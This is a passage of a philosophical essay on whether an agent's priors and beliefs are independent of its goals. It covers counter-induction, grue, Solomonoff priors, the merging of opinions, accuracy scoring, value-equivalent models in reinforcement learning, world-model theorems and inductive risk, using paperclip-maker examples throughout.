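Each row sums to 1, so nobody could sell the first or third person a set of bets that is bound to lose. When the first toss lands heads, both people cross out the two results that begin with tails and scale up the other two, as conditionalization requires. The first person then gives a second head a probability of 2/3, and the third person, the counter-inductivist, gives it 1/3. Unlike the roulette player who feels that black is due, the counter-inductivist is consistent, because their prior makes a run of heads evidence for tails.

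### Green, grue and no free lunch

Telling the counter-inductivist to expect the future to resemble the past is empty advice until we say in what respect, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first new emerald we examine after that date will be green if it resembles the earlier ones in being green, but blue if it resembles them in being grue.

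Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it depends on the language we start with. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. We may be right that green is the more natural property, but we can't learn that from the emeralds in the museum.

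We could avoid favouring any pattern by giving every possible sequence of coin tosses the same credence, but then we couldn't learn from the tosses. Being neutral between sequences therefore differs from being neutral between biases. Eleven tosses have 2,048 possible sequences. Ten heads rule out all but two, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so our credence in another head is still 1/2, as it would be after a million heads. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, makes the same point with a castaway whose first 17 birds are all green. The castaway can expect the next bird to be green only if their prior already favoured worlds in which such patterns continue.

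The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, generalises this. All methods of prediction do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible way those cases could turn out, giving each equal weight. With the coin, for each sequence in which a forecaster gets the next toss right, there is another, identical up to that point, in which the same forecast is wrong.

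The theorem implies that anyone who prefers one method of learning to another is relying on an assumption about which worlds are more likely. It is sometimes taken to mean that no method is better than any other, but that would follow only if the equal weights were the right ones. Equal weights are themselves a prior, and a strange one, since someone who held it would see no connection between past sunrises and tomorrow's.

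### A prior for simple worlds

Ray Solomonoff made the most ambitious proposal for such an assumption in the 1960s. He treated every program that could run on some universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer, as a hypothesis about what we will observe. His simplicity prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If "print heads forever" is ten bits shorter than "print heads ten times and then tails forever", it starts with 1,024 times the weight, and seeing ten heads doesn't change that ratio.

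However, program lengths depend on the machine. Goodman's problem returns if the machine has a built-in instruction for grue and needs extra code for programs about green things. The effect is limited because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 20 bits, changing machines can alter a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to about a million. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats the choice of machine as arbitrary, since it changes only the constants in the relevant theorems. A factor of a million matters little when an agent has unlimited data, but it could easily determine what an agent believes after ten observations.

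In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai objects that a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet anyone who inspected Solomonoff's prior could work out which machine it was based on. Evolution may have given us a sensible prior, through genes that carry information about the world before we observe anything. But Dai replies that, insofar as evolution worked like a learner, it must have had a prior of its own, whose origin is just as hard to explain.

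### When different priors converge

The choice of prior would matter less if evidence eventually made it irrelevant. Suppose the coin from the opening example turns out to land heads nine times in ten. The three people's credences in heads on the next toss would develop like this:

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Uniform prior | Prior worth 100 heads and 100 tails | Counter-inductive prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
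| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The first two people end up agreeing, but the third never agrees with them. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 explains the agreement. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the theorem for two agents who agree about which events have probability zero. If they see the same endless stream of observations, their credences merge, meaning that the largest gap between their credences in any future event shrinks towards zero. Both agents are certain in advance that this will happen.

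The counter-inductivist fails the condition. Under their rule, every surplus of heads makes tails more likely, so they are certain from the start that heads will make up exactly half of all tosses in the long run. The uniform prior gives that outcome zero probability, as it does any other exact proportion. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the condition is also essentially necessary, so we should not expect the opinions of agents who violate it to merge.

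Even a small initial credence in the uniform prior would have been enough for the evidence to overturn counter-induction. Suppose someone starts with a credence of one in a thousand that the uniform prior gives the right probabilities, and otherwise trusts the counter-inductive one. The uniform prior gave ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11. The counter-inductive prior gave them 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 and so on down to 1/11, which is about one in 40 million. After ten heads, conditionalization makes this person more than 3,600 to 1 confident in the uniform prior. An agent can remain a counter-inductivist after such evidence only if it ruled out the alternatives beforehand.

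*Change My View?* (2026) uses Nielsen and Stewart's term "optimistic thesis" for the hope that rational agents with the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. The merging theorem only partly supports this hope. It puts no limit on how long agreement might take. For example, a prior equivalent to having seen a coin land heads a million times and tails a million times would hardly change after 10,000 tosses. The theorem also concerns only future observations, and two agents can agree about all of those while disagreeing about what produces them.

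Suppose Ann and Bob want to know whether a remote valley is wet or dry, and each starts with a credence of 0.5. Their only evidence is an automatic weather station that may have been wired backwards. Ann's credence that the wiring is correct is 0.9, and Bob's is 0.1. The station reports dry weather every day. Either the valley is dry and the wiring is correct, or the valley is wet and the wiring is reversed, and both possibilities predict the same reports. Ann's credence that the valley is dry rises to 0.9 while Bob's falls to 0.1, and further reports will never bring their credences closer.

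Uncertainty about what a signal means is a well-known source of lasting disagreement. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that agents who conditionalize can move apart on every question they are considering at once, even when no side question, such as the wiring, divides them. Ann and Bob could visit the valley, and capable agents can usually find new kinds of evidence, which makes permanent disagreement rarer but doesn't rule it out.

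### Questions that no proof settles

Some disagreements would survive any amount of investigation. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no size of infinity lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that can express basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided in this way.

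Logical induction is a method for assigning credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a stock market in which each statement is a share and the day's price is the reasoner's credence, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. The defining condition, as Levine (2026) gives it in *Math for AI Safety*, is that no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks only a bounded amount can make an unbounded profit. If the price of a statement swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that the final prices are also coherent and non-dogmatic, meaning that an undecidable statement never ends up with a credence of 0 or 1.

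In an intermediate case, two logical inductors can settle on different credences in the same undecidable statement. Jessica Taylor uses this example in arguing for the obliqueness thesis. It shows that even ideal reasoning need not lead every agent to the same beliefs. But these credences don't stay separate and fixed, as a utility function is supposed to. A reasoner usually can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable. And if it proves that one undecidable statement implies another, it has to stop giving the second a lower credence than the first, so even these credences change with reflection.

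Taylor is right that an agent's beliefs depend partly on choices that reasoning constrains but does not settle. This is a problem for anyone who expects all capable agents to have the same beliefs. It is less of a problem for the independence claim, since two agents could have different credences in the continuum hypothesis and both still want paperclips.

### Three readings of the freedom

The freedom to choose a prior may be an illusion, because rationality may pick out a single correct one that nobody has found yet. The best-known candidate for a rule that would identify it is the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal credence to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, applies it to the example of a six-year-old godson who knows only that Joe, Donald and Jo are standing for president.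 Treating the three alike gives each a credence of 1/3. But the boy could first divide his credence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, then split the second half between Donald and Jo. That gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and nothing he knows makes either division the right one.

Pettigrew thinks that anyone who believes in a single correct prior should give a worked-out account of it, and that the efforts of Keynes, Carnap and others show how hard this is. Still, we can reject many priors without knowing which is best. Schwarz holds that rationality has substantive requirements as well as coherence, and that expecting a blue bird after 17 green ones violates the substantive requirements. On this view the counter-inductive prior is a mistake, though there may be several sensible priors.

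A second reading accepts that several priors are rational. During the vote count for the 2020 American election, Pettigrew's friends followed the same results, but some were nearly certain that Biden had won while others withheld judgement. Perhaps none of them was unreasonable. But if several sets of credences are rational, someone could seemingly switch between them at will, which looks very unreasonable. Pettigrew replies that anyone who still relies on their present credences will expect them to be more accurate than any others, and so has no reason to switch. They could instead abandon their credences and choose afresh, but Pettigrew thinks such a choice is neither rational nor irrational.

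Final goals seem to work much the same way. A paperclip-maker deciding whether to start collecting stamps will judge the change by how many paperclips it leads to, and will decline. It would have a reason to change only if it judged by something other than its present goal.

The third reading treats the prior as a kind of goal. Dai considers four interpretations of probability. The first is that only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one. The second is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others. The fourth is that all possible worlds are real, and a probability measures how much the agent cares about each. Dai leans towards the fourth because every interpretation involves something arbitrary, and we are used to the idea that what someone cares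 about can be arbitrary. Vladimir Nesov similarly holds that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other, since both are part of an agent's preferences.

The forum writer Coscott explains in *terminal and instrumental beliefs* how probabilities could be treated as degrees of concern, using a coin with a 90 per cent probability of heads. An agent with this view would care nine times as much about futures where the coin lands heads as about those where it lands tails. It would therefore rather receive a dollar in the heads futures, but this doesn't mean it wants the coin to land heads. The expected-utility rule leads to the same choices whether the weight on each world is called a credence or a degree of concern.

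Coscott also tries to allow for mistaken beliefs. On this view, most beliefs are like instrumental goals, because we hold them because of other beliefs and can be wrong about the connection. Someone who expects a trick coin to behave like an ordinary one has made this kind of mistake. But a basic preference for simple hypotheses would be like a final goal and could not be mistaken.

In the comments on Dai's post, one critic asks why, in that case, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes our way. Dai answers that we don't care only about those worlds and can't decide to, any more than we can decide to be delighted by everything. If learning that all possible worlds are real wouldn't lead you to put your savings into lottery tickets, you presumably care about the worlds where the tickets lose.

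This reply explains why most of us don't have a wishful prior, but not what would be wrong with having one. A gambler who cared only about the winning worlds would make no mistake by spending everything on tickets, even though nearly all of the gambler's counterparts would end up poor. The reading also depends heavily on the assumption that all possible worlds are real. If there is only one real world and the ticket loses in it, the gambler was wrong about something, and it seems perverse to call that error a difference in taste.

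### Scoring credences

If credences can be wrong, we might be able to measure how wrong they are with a scoring rule and use the result to select a prior. The best-known scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better.

The walker with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain receives a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have received a penalty of 0.50 either way, so the walker could have been more accurate whatever the weather. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that anyone with incoherent credences could likewise have been more accurate whatever happened, and that such credences are therefore irrational. His argument for coherence relies only on accuracy, not on money or bets.

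But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), no alternative beats a coherent set of credences in every possible case. Joyce's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the coherent people who saw ten heads over another. If the next toss lands heads, the first person's penalty is about 0.01 and the counter-inductivist's is about 1.68, and if it lands tails these are reversed. Comparing *expected* penalties doesn't help either, because they depend on whose credences we use to calculate them. The first person expects a penalty of about 0.15 for their own credences and 1.54 for the counter-inductivist's, while the counter-inductivist expects the reverse.

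Under the scoring rules that philosophers favour, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. A rule without this feature would be rather odd, since it would encourage people to abandon their credences without new evidence. But the feature also means that accuracy alone cannot determine which credences to start with.

Some philosophers doubt that accuracy can explain even the norms of evidence. Easwaran and Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and whose credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These credences are incoherent, but under the Brier score, every alternative that is sure to be more accurate changes the 0.7, the only one that matched the evidence. Joyce and Pettigrew have replied, and Meacham in turn challenges their attempts to justify evidential norms by accuracy alone.

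### Attitudes to epistemic risk

William James wrote in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that people may reasonably differ in how they balance them. Pettigrew uses this idea to explain how rational people can have different priors. Before any evidence comes in, an agent has no credences from which to calculate a prior's expected accuracy score. Pettigrew proposes that the agent instead give one weight to the best case, another to the second-best, and so on down to the worst, and pick the prior with the best weighted score. Someone more cautious about error gives more weight to the bad cases, and so may pick a different prior from someone bolder.

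We can work this out for the godson using the Brier score. Suppose he is choosing between a credence of 1/3 in each candidate and credences of 1/2 in a favourite, 1/3 in a runner-up and 1/6 in an outsider.

| Who wins | Penalty for 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | Penalty for 1/3 each |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| The runner-up | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| The outsider | 1.06 | 0.67 |

With cautious weights of 1/6 for the best case, 1/3 for the middle one and 1/2 for the worst, the uneven credences have a weighted penalty of 0.83, so he should prefer 1/3 each. With bold weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, their weighted penalty is only 0.61, so he should prefer the uneven ones. Pettigrew's rule doesn't determine which candidate should be the favourite, so a bold child can choose from six priors. He then conditionalizes like everyone else, but his early attitude to risk continues to influence his beliefs.

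If Pettigrew is right, rational belief depends on something like a value, because evidence cannot determine how much we should mind being badly wrong. This value concerns only accuracy, so a boy who wants Joe to win and one who wants him to lose could have the same attitude to epistemic risk and choose the same prior.

The proposal has trouble with learning. Pettigrew considers an urn that holds either one green ball and three purple ones or three green and one purple. You draw a ball, put it back and draw again. The two possible urns and the four possible pairs of draws make eight possibilities, and a cautious agent gives each a credence of 1/8. After drawing a green ball, this agent still has a credence of 1/2 that the urn is mostly green and 1/2 that the next ball will be green. We could require credences to match known chances, so that the credence in drawing green, given a mostly green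 urn, is 3/4. If both urns start out equally likely, the first green ball then raises the credence that the urn is mostly green to 3/4 and that the second ball will be green to 5/8. But under Pettigrew's rule, only someone who gives more than half of their weight to the two best cases out of eight could have these starting credences.

Pettigrew accepts that the cautious agent who learns nothing is rational. Schwarz thinks this is the proposal's biggest flaw, and that bold agents are no better off, because the rule also lets them swap the worlds around and expect blue birds after green ones. Schwarz argues that the proposal wrongly treats all worlds as equally relevant before weighing the risks, whereas a rational agent gives less weight to sceptical scenarios from the start. This objection is persuasive because a taste for risk might explain why one sensible person is more confident than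 another, but not why both expect the next bird to be green.

### Free but answerable

A prior, like a goal, is a free parameter. An agent needs a prior before it can learn anything, coherence allows many different priors, and an agent considering whether to replace its prior will use the credences it already has.

Unlike a goal, a prior can be scored against the truth. After ten heads, we can compare the uniform prior, which gave this result a probability of 1/11, with the counter-inductive prior, which gave it one in 40 million. The counter-inductivist may answer that a method with such a bad record is due for a success. That answer is as coherent as the rule itself, but it doesn't improve the record. If a paperclip-maker never makes a paperclip, its goal is unfulfilled but not inaccurate, and we could criticise the goal only by appealing to some other goal or standard.

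The difference between beliefs and preferences is smallest for questions whose answers an agent never learns, such as whether the continuum hypothesis is true or what is in a valley that nobody can visit. For most of what an agent deals with, though, it regularly sees whether its expectations were right. A paperclip-making machine that applied the counter-inductive rule to everything would expect its wire to stop bending because it had always bent before, and would make very few paperclips. An agent's priors therefore affect how capable it is, whatever its goals, so a highly capable agent cannot have just any prior.

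## How goals affect what an agent models and how much evidence it demands

Agents with very different goals all need priors that let them learn, but they needn't end up with the same beliefs. An agent's goals can influence which questions it asks and how sure it has to be before it treats an answer as settled. A paperclip-maker has reason to learn a great deal about wire and very little about opera, and it may want more evidence before buying a factory than before buying a stapler.

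### Junk beliefs and junk questions

Anyone who believes that it is raining could infer that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on forever. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought such inferences would waste the mind's limited capacity. In *Change in View* (1986) he proposed a rule of clutter avoidance, that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", and used it to argue that we needn't believe everything that follows from our beliefs.

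*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) examines a stricter version by Jane Friedman. Under it, people may not believe any answer to a question if settling that question would serve none of their interests, however good their evidence. Friedman concludes that either evidence alone never requires or permits a belief, or our interests regularly override what the evidence requires.

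Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care what your neighbour does, but you overhear their name on the bus and wonder whether they will take one. Friedman's principle against junk beliefs forbids you to conclude that they will, which Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find very hard to accept. A defender could reply that asking a question gives you an interest in the answer. But then wondering about something would be enough to stop a belief about it from being junk, whether or not the belief was useful, and the principle would no longer make belief depend on practical interests.

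They suggest instead that we ought not to *ask* junk questions, which leaves open how we should answer them. If the directions to some hidden money are scattered through a library book of bird trivia, you have to read the book closely to find them. You will pick up facts about geese on the way, and there is nothing wrong with believing them. But it would be a mistake to stop reading to wonder which species lays the most eggs.

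*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, more ambitiously, that intelligence depends on values because values pick out which possibilities are relevant. An intelligence separated from values would face the frame problem, in which the possibilities to consider multiply too fast for any computer to search. This is a good objection to an intelligence with no goals at all. But an agent that makes paperclips has a goal, so it can ignore most facts about opera because they have no bearing on paperclips. It would still need to learn which facts tend to matter, since almost anything could affect the price of wire.

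### Counting windows

In a later paper, *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) argues that norms of inquiry (zetetic norms, from a Greek word for seeking) conflict with familiar norms of belief. In one example, someone needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has, and stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour to count them. During that hour they could learn many other things by watching the crowd or working out what time it is in Shanghai, but if they do too much of this, they will lose count.

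Friedman's principle is that if we want to figure out the answer to a question, we ought to do what is necessary to figure it out. So the person counting ought not to form many of those other beliefs. But a standard norm of evidence permits anyone with excellent evidence for a claim to believe it, so it permits beliefs that Friedman's principle forbids. Some philosophers hold the stronger norm that we *ought* to believe whatever we have excellent evidence for, and nobody can follow that norm while counting properly.

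An obvious response is that only norms of belief are epistemic, and that a rule about taking means to an end is practical. Falbo (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* Friedman replies that the principle tells us how to get from ignorance to knowledge, which makes it as epistemic as a norm against being closed-minded. Instrumentalists think that *every* epistemic norm is about taking means to ends, and they still count those norms as epistemic.

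Others try to remove the conflict. Haziza, in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that we can keep both sorts of norm, and David Thorstad's *Inquiry and the epistemic* holds that they answer different kinds of normative question. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out that the person counting goes wrong before forming any stray belief, because it takes attention to look over at the station and wonder whether more people are going in than coming out. Forming the belief after that takes little further effort.

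This last diagnosis seems the most helpful for understanding how beliefs relate to goals. Wanting to count windows gives the person a reason to look away from the crowd, but not to think that the crowd is small. If they form a belief about the crowd, they should base it on what they can see, and Friedman's example gives no reason to doubt that.

### One bit of memory

Goals matter more when an agent can't keep everything it has learned. Suppose two robots leave a depot each morning and pass a board that shows whether the bridge is open and whether the market is. The bridge and the market are each open on half of all days, independently of each other. Later the robots reach a fork in the road, where they can no longer see the board. Each robot has only one bit of memory, enough to store the answer to one yes-or-no question.

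The parcel robot should turn left if the bridge is open and right if it is closed. The egg robot should do the same based on whether the market is open. Each earns 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one. If the parcel robot remembers the bridge, it earns 1 every day, but if it remembers the market, it has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. The egg robot earns 1 every day if it remembers the market and 0.5 on average if it remembers the bridge. So the parcel robot should remember the bridge, and the egg robot should remember the market.

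At the fork, the parcel robot knows about the bridge and has a credence of 0.5 that the market is open, while the egg robot knows about the market and has a credence of 0.5 about the bridge. They started with the same prior and saw the same board. Neither made a mistake, and neither robot's goal made it believe anything false. Their beliefs differ because conditionalization assumes that an agent retains its evidence, and these robots had to choose what to retain.

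Now suppose one robot does both jobs, each on half of all days, and learns only at the fork which job it has. With one bit of memory, it can earn at most 0.75 on average, for example by always remembering the bridge. With two bits it can earn 1, so a robot with a wider range of tasks needs to remember more facts about its world.

### Models that are equally good for a purpose

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, has a precise version of this idea. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state a number, typically the total reward the agent expects from there on. To work out the value of a state s under a policy π, an agent can repeatedly apply the Bellman update,

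(T_π v)(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ · v(s′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions the policy might choose and the states they might lead to, so it depends on the agent's world model, its account of how the environment responds to its actions.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and value functions if they yield the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in the set. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can plan equally well with either model.

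Suppose a path leads to a hill with probability 0.5, a lake with probability 0.3 and a wood with probability 0.2. If we ignore immediate rewards and γ, the value of taking the path is the average value of the places it leads to, weighted by their probabilities.

| Model (hill, lake, wood) | Value if only the hill is worth 10 | Value if only the lake is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True model: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
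| No-lake model: 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Even model: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A robot whose only goal is the hill loses nothing by using the no-lake model, or any other model that gives the hill a probability of 0.5. If the robot must also be able to pursue the lake, its model has to give the lake a probability of 0.3. That leaves 0.2 for the wood, so only the true model remains. Adding a third goal, on which the hill is worth 10 and the lake 20, would rule out no more models, because any model that gets the first two values right also gets this one right.

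Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Adding policies or value functions can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. If the set contains the true model, a varied enough collection of policies and functions rules out every other model. Adding a value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't change the set. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) emphasises that a narrower range of policies and functions leaves an agent with more models to choose from, some of which may be much simpler.

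An agent with limited capacity may even do better with a model that fits the evidence worse. Suppose the hill-seeking robot can represent only two models of the path, (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45). A standard statistical method picks the model that makes the observations most probable. With enough data, that will be (0.45, 0.33, 0.22), because it is roughly right about everything. But (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) is exactly right about the hill, so it is better for planning. Grimm and colleagues recommend taking a model's intended use into account when training it, and they think this partly explains the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games.

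Here the robot's goal affects both which question it asks and which errors it tolerates. But the robot would make a further mistake if it took its crude model at face value and bet that the path hardly ever leads to the lake. A sensible designer would have it trust the model only for questions about the hill.

### What a wide range of goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and does not choose at random.

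A goal in this theorem is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must do at least 90 per cent as well as an ideal agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P that is wrong by at most

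√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001 steps. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so an agent must handle goals about a hundred times as long to make it ten times smaller. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as an ideal one, the error at 10,001 steps is at most about 0.022.

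The proof works by offering the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7. We tell the agent to pull it ten times and to commit in advance to the gate opening either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a probability of about 0.65. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of about 0.62. An ideal agent will therefore switch to "at most" when r reaches 7, and from this we can infer that the probability of the gate opening is roughly 0.7, without looking inside the agent or touching the lever.

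The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from its choices. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, then with 101 steps and δ = 0.1 the error could be almost 0.005, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is.

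The result does not depend heavily on the requirement that agents do well on *every* goal, which looks unrealistic. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the models recovered from them shrank at about the predicted rate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only good *average* performance on a set of test goals and allows the agent to choose at random.

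Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes points out that the goals still concern the true state of the environment, so an agent might achieve one without knowing that it had. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the hidden facts at all. Nayebi similarly argues that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that the goals never test.

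These theorems fit well with value equivalence, since both imply that a wide range of goals leaves little room for a wrong model. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) also found that agents with quite different goals learned much the same things. They trained agents on a simulated car that has to get up a hill, some to reach certain positions and others to reach certain speeds. They then searched for the world model that would make each agent's value estimates consistent with the Bellman equation, and the models they found were nearly identical.

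Letcher and colleagues also tested how many goals are needed to recover an agent's model, using three versions of a simulated building with four rooms. One goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when nothing was random, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent might be teleported. Even without randomness, one goal isn't always enough. If the only goal in a maze is to reach the exit, an agent's value estimates may reveal only how far each square is from the exit, so squares at the same distance will look alike.

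These results do not show that every capable agent has an accurate model of everything. The "goals" in them are tasks that someone could set the agent, and a paperclip-maker has only one final goal. But making paperclips in a changing world involves finding metal, repairing machines and dealing with suppliers, and each of these is a separate task. The more varied its sub-goals, the closer a paperclip-maker comes to satisfying the results' assumptions. If it only feeds wire into one machine, it can remain ignorant of nearly everything else.

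Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, but they don't show that the agent uses this information to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. Their method also relies on knowing which goal the agent is pursuing at the time. Levine notes of a related result that recovering a model from behaviour is much harder without that knowledge.

### How sure is sure enough

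An agent's goals may affect whether it accepts an answer on the evidence it has. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this is true even of scientists, whose job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

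We can turn this into a rule. Let p be the scientist's credence that the drug is safe, c1 the cost of wrongly accepting that it is safe, and c2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c1, and rejecting has an expected cost of p · c2. Accepting is therefore better when p is greater than

c1 / (c1 + c2).

If wrongly accepting the hypothesis about the drug is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold for accepting it is 0.99. For the belt buckles the ratio might be 3 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.75. A scientist with a credence of 0.95 in both hypotheses should accept the one about the buckles but not the one about the drug.

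Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. People use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and the consequences of being wrong differ for each. We might want to be surer that a vaccine is free of live virus if it is for children than if it is for animals, so a scientist can't apply a single threshold for acceptance. On this view, scientists' credences are again separate from the utilities of the people who act on them.

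Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95, a scientist has to accept a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.95. That too is uncertain, so the scientist must again decide how much evidence is enough. If they report only a probability for the second hypothesis, they have to accept a third, and so on.

This regress resembles the Tortoise's, and we can stop it in a similar way. Having a credence of 0.95 does not require accepting a claim about one's credence, just as drawing an inference does not require accepting a premise that licenses it. A walker can be fairly confident of rain without having a view about exactly how confident they are. The regress is more of a problem when scientists publish such numbers, because writing "0.95" in a report is an action. A scientist who fears that readers will rely on the number too heavily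 may have good reason to check it again or give a range.

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, for example, pathologists looking at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability from them. Calling too many of them cancerous could lead to needless regulation, and calling too few could endanger the public.

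In practice, people and machines have to treat some things as settled, even if a pathologist could in principle give every slide a probability and a statistician could carry all of these through to the end. The small doubts they drop can add up. Suppose an agent accepts 20 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.95, and then treats them as certain. It will be sure that all 20 are true, although the probability of this is only about 0.36. An agent with more to lose from errors might have kept those doubts and so reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. The threshold at which an agent accepts a claim can therefore affect its later credences, at least if it forgets that it rounded the earlier ones.

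In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which they count as reasons for accepting a claim, from an indirect role, in which they help us judge whether the evidence is sufficient. She allows values only the indirect role when scientists are assessing evidence. For example, scientists may demand more evidence that a drug is safe because it could be dangerous, but they may not count the profit from selling it as evidence of its safety.

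### Knowledge and stakes

Some philosophers think that the stakes affect whether we *know* something. Jason Stanley discusses a well-known example in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Hannah is driving past the bank on a Friday with a cheque to pay in. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on when she pays it in, it seems that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. But if she has an important bill to pay and no money in her account, it seems that she doesn't know and ought to check, even though her evidence is the same.

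Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). They argue that if you know something, it is well enough supported for you to act on it. We can know things without being certain of them, but when the stakes are high enough, anything short of certainty may be too little to act on. So raising the stakes can take away someone's knowledge even if their evidence stays the same.

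We can explain what Hannah should do without supposing that she loses knowledge. Suppose her credence that the bank will be open tomorrow is 0.95, and queuing today is a loss of 1. If finding the bank closed would be a loss of 2, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so she should drive on. If it would be a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5 and she should queue, though her credence is still 0.95. Someone who rejects Fantl and McGrath's link can say that Hannah knows the bank will be open but the risk is too great for her to rely on it. That sounds odd, which is perhaps the best evidence for the link.

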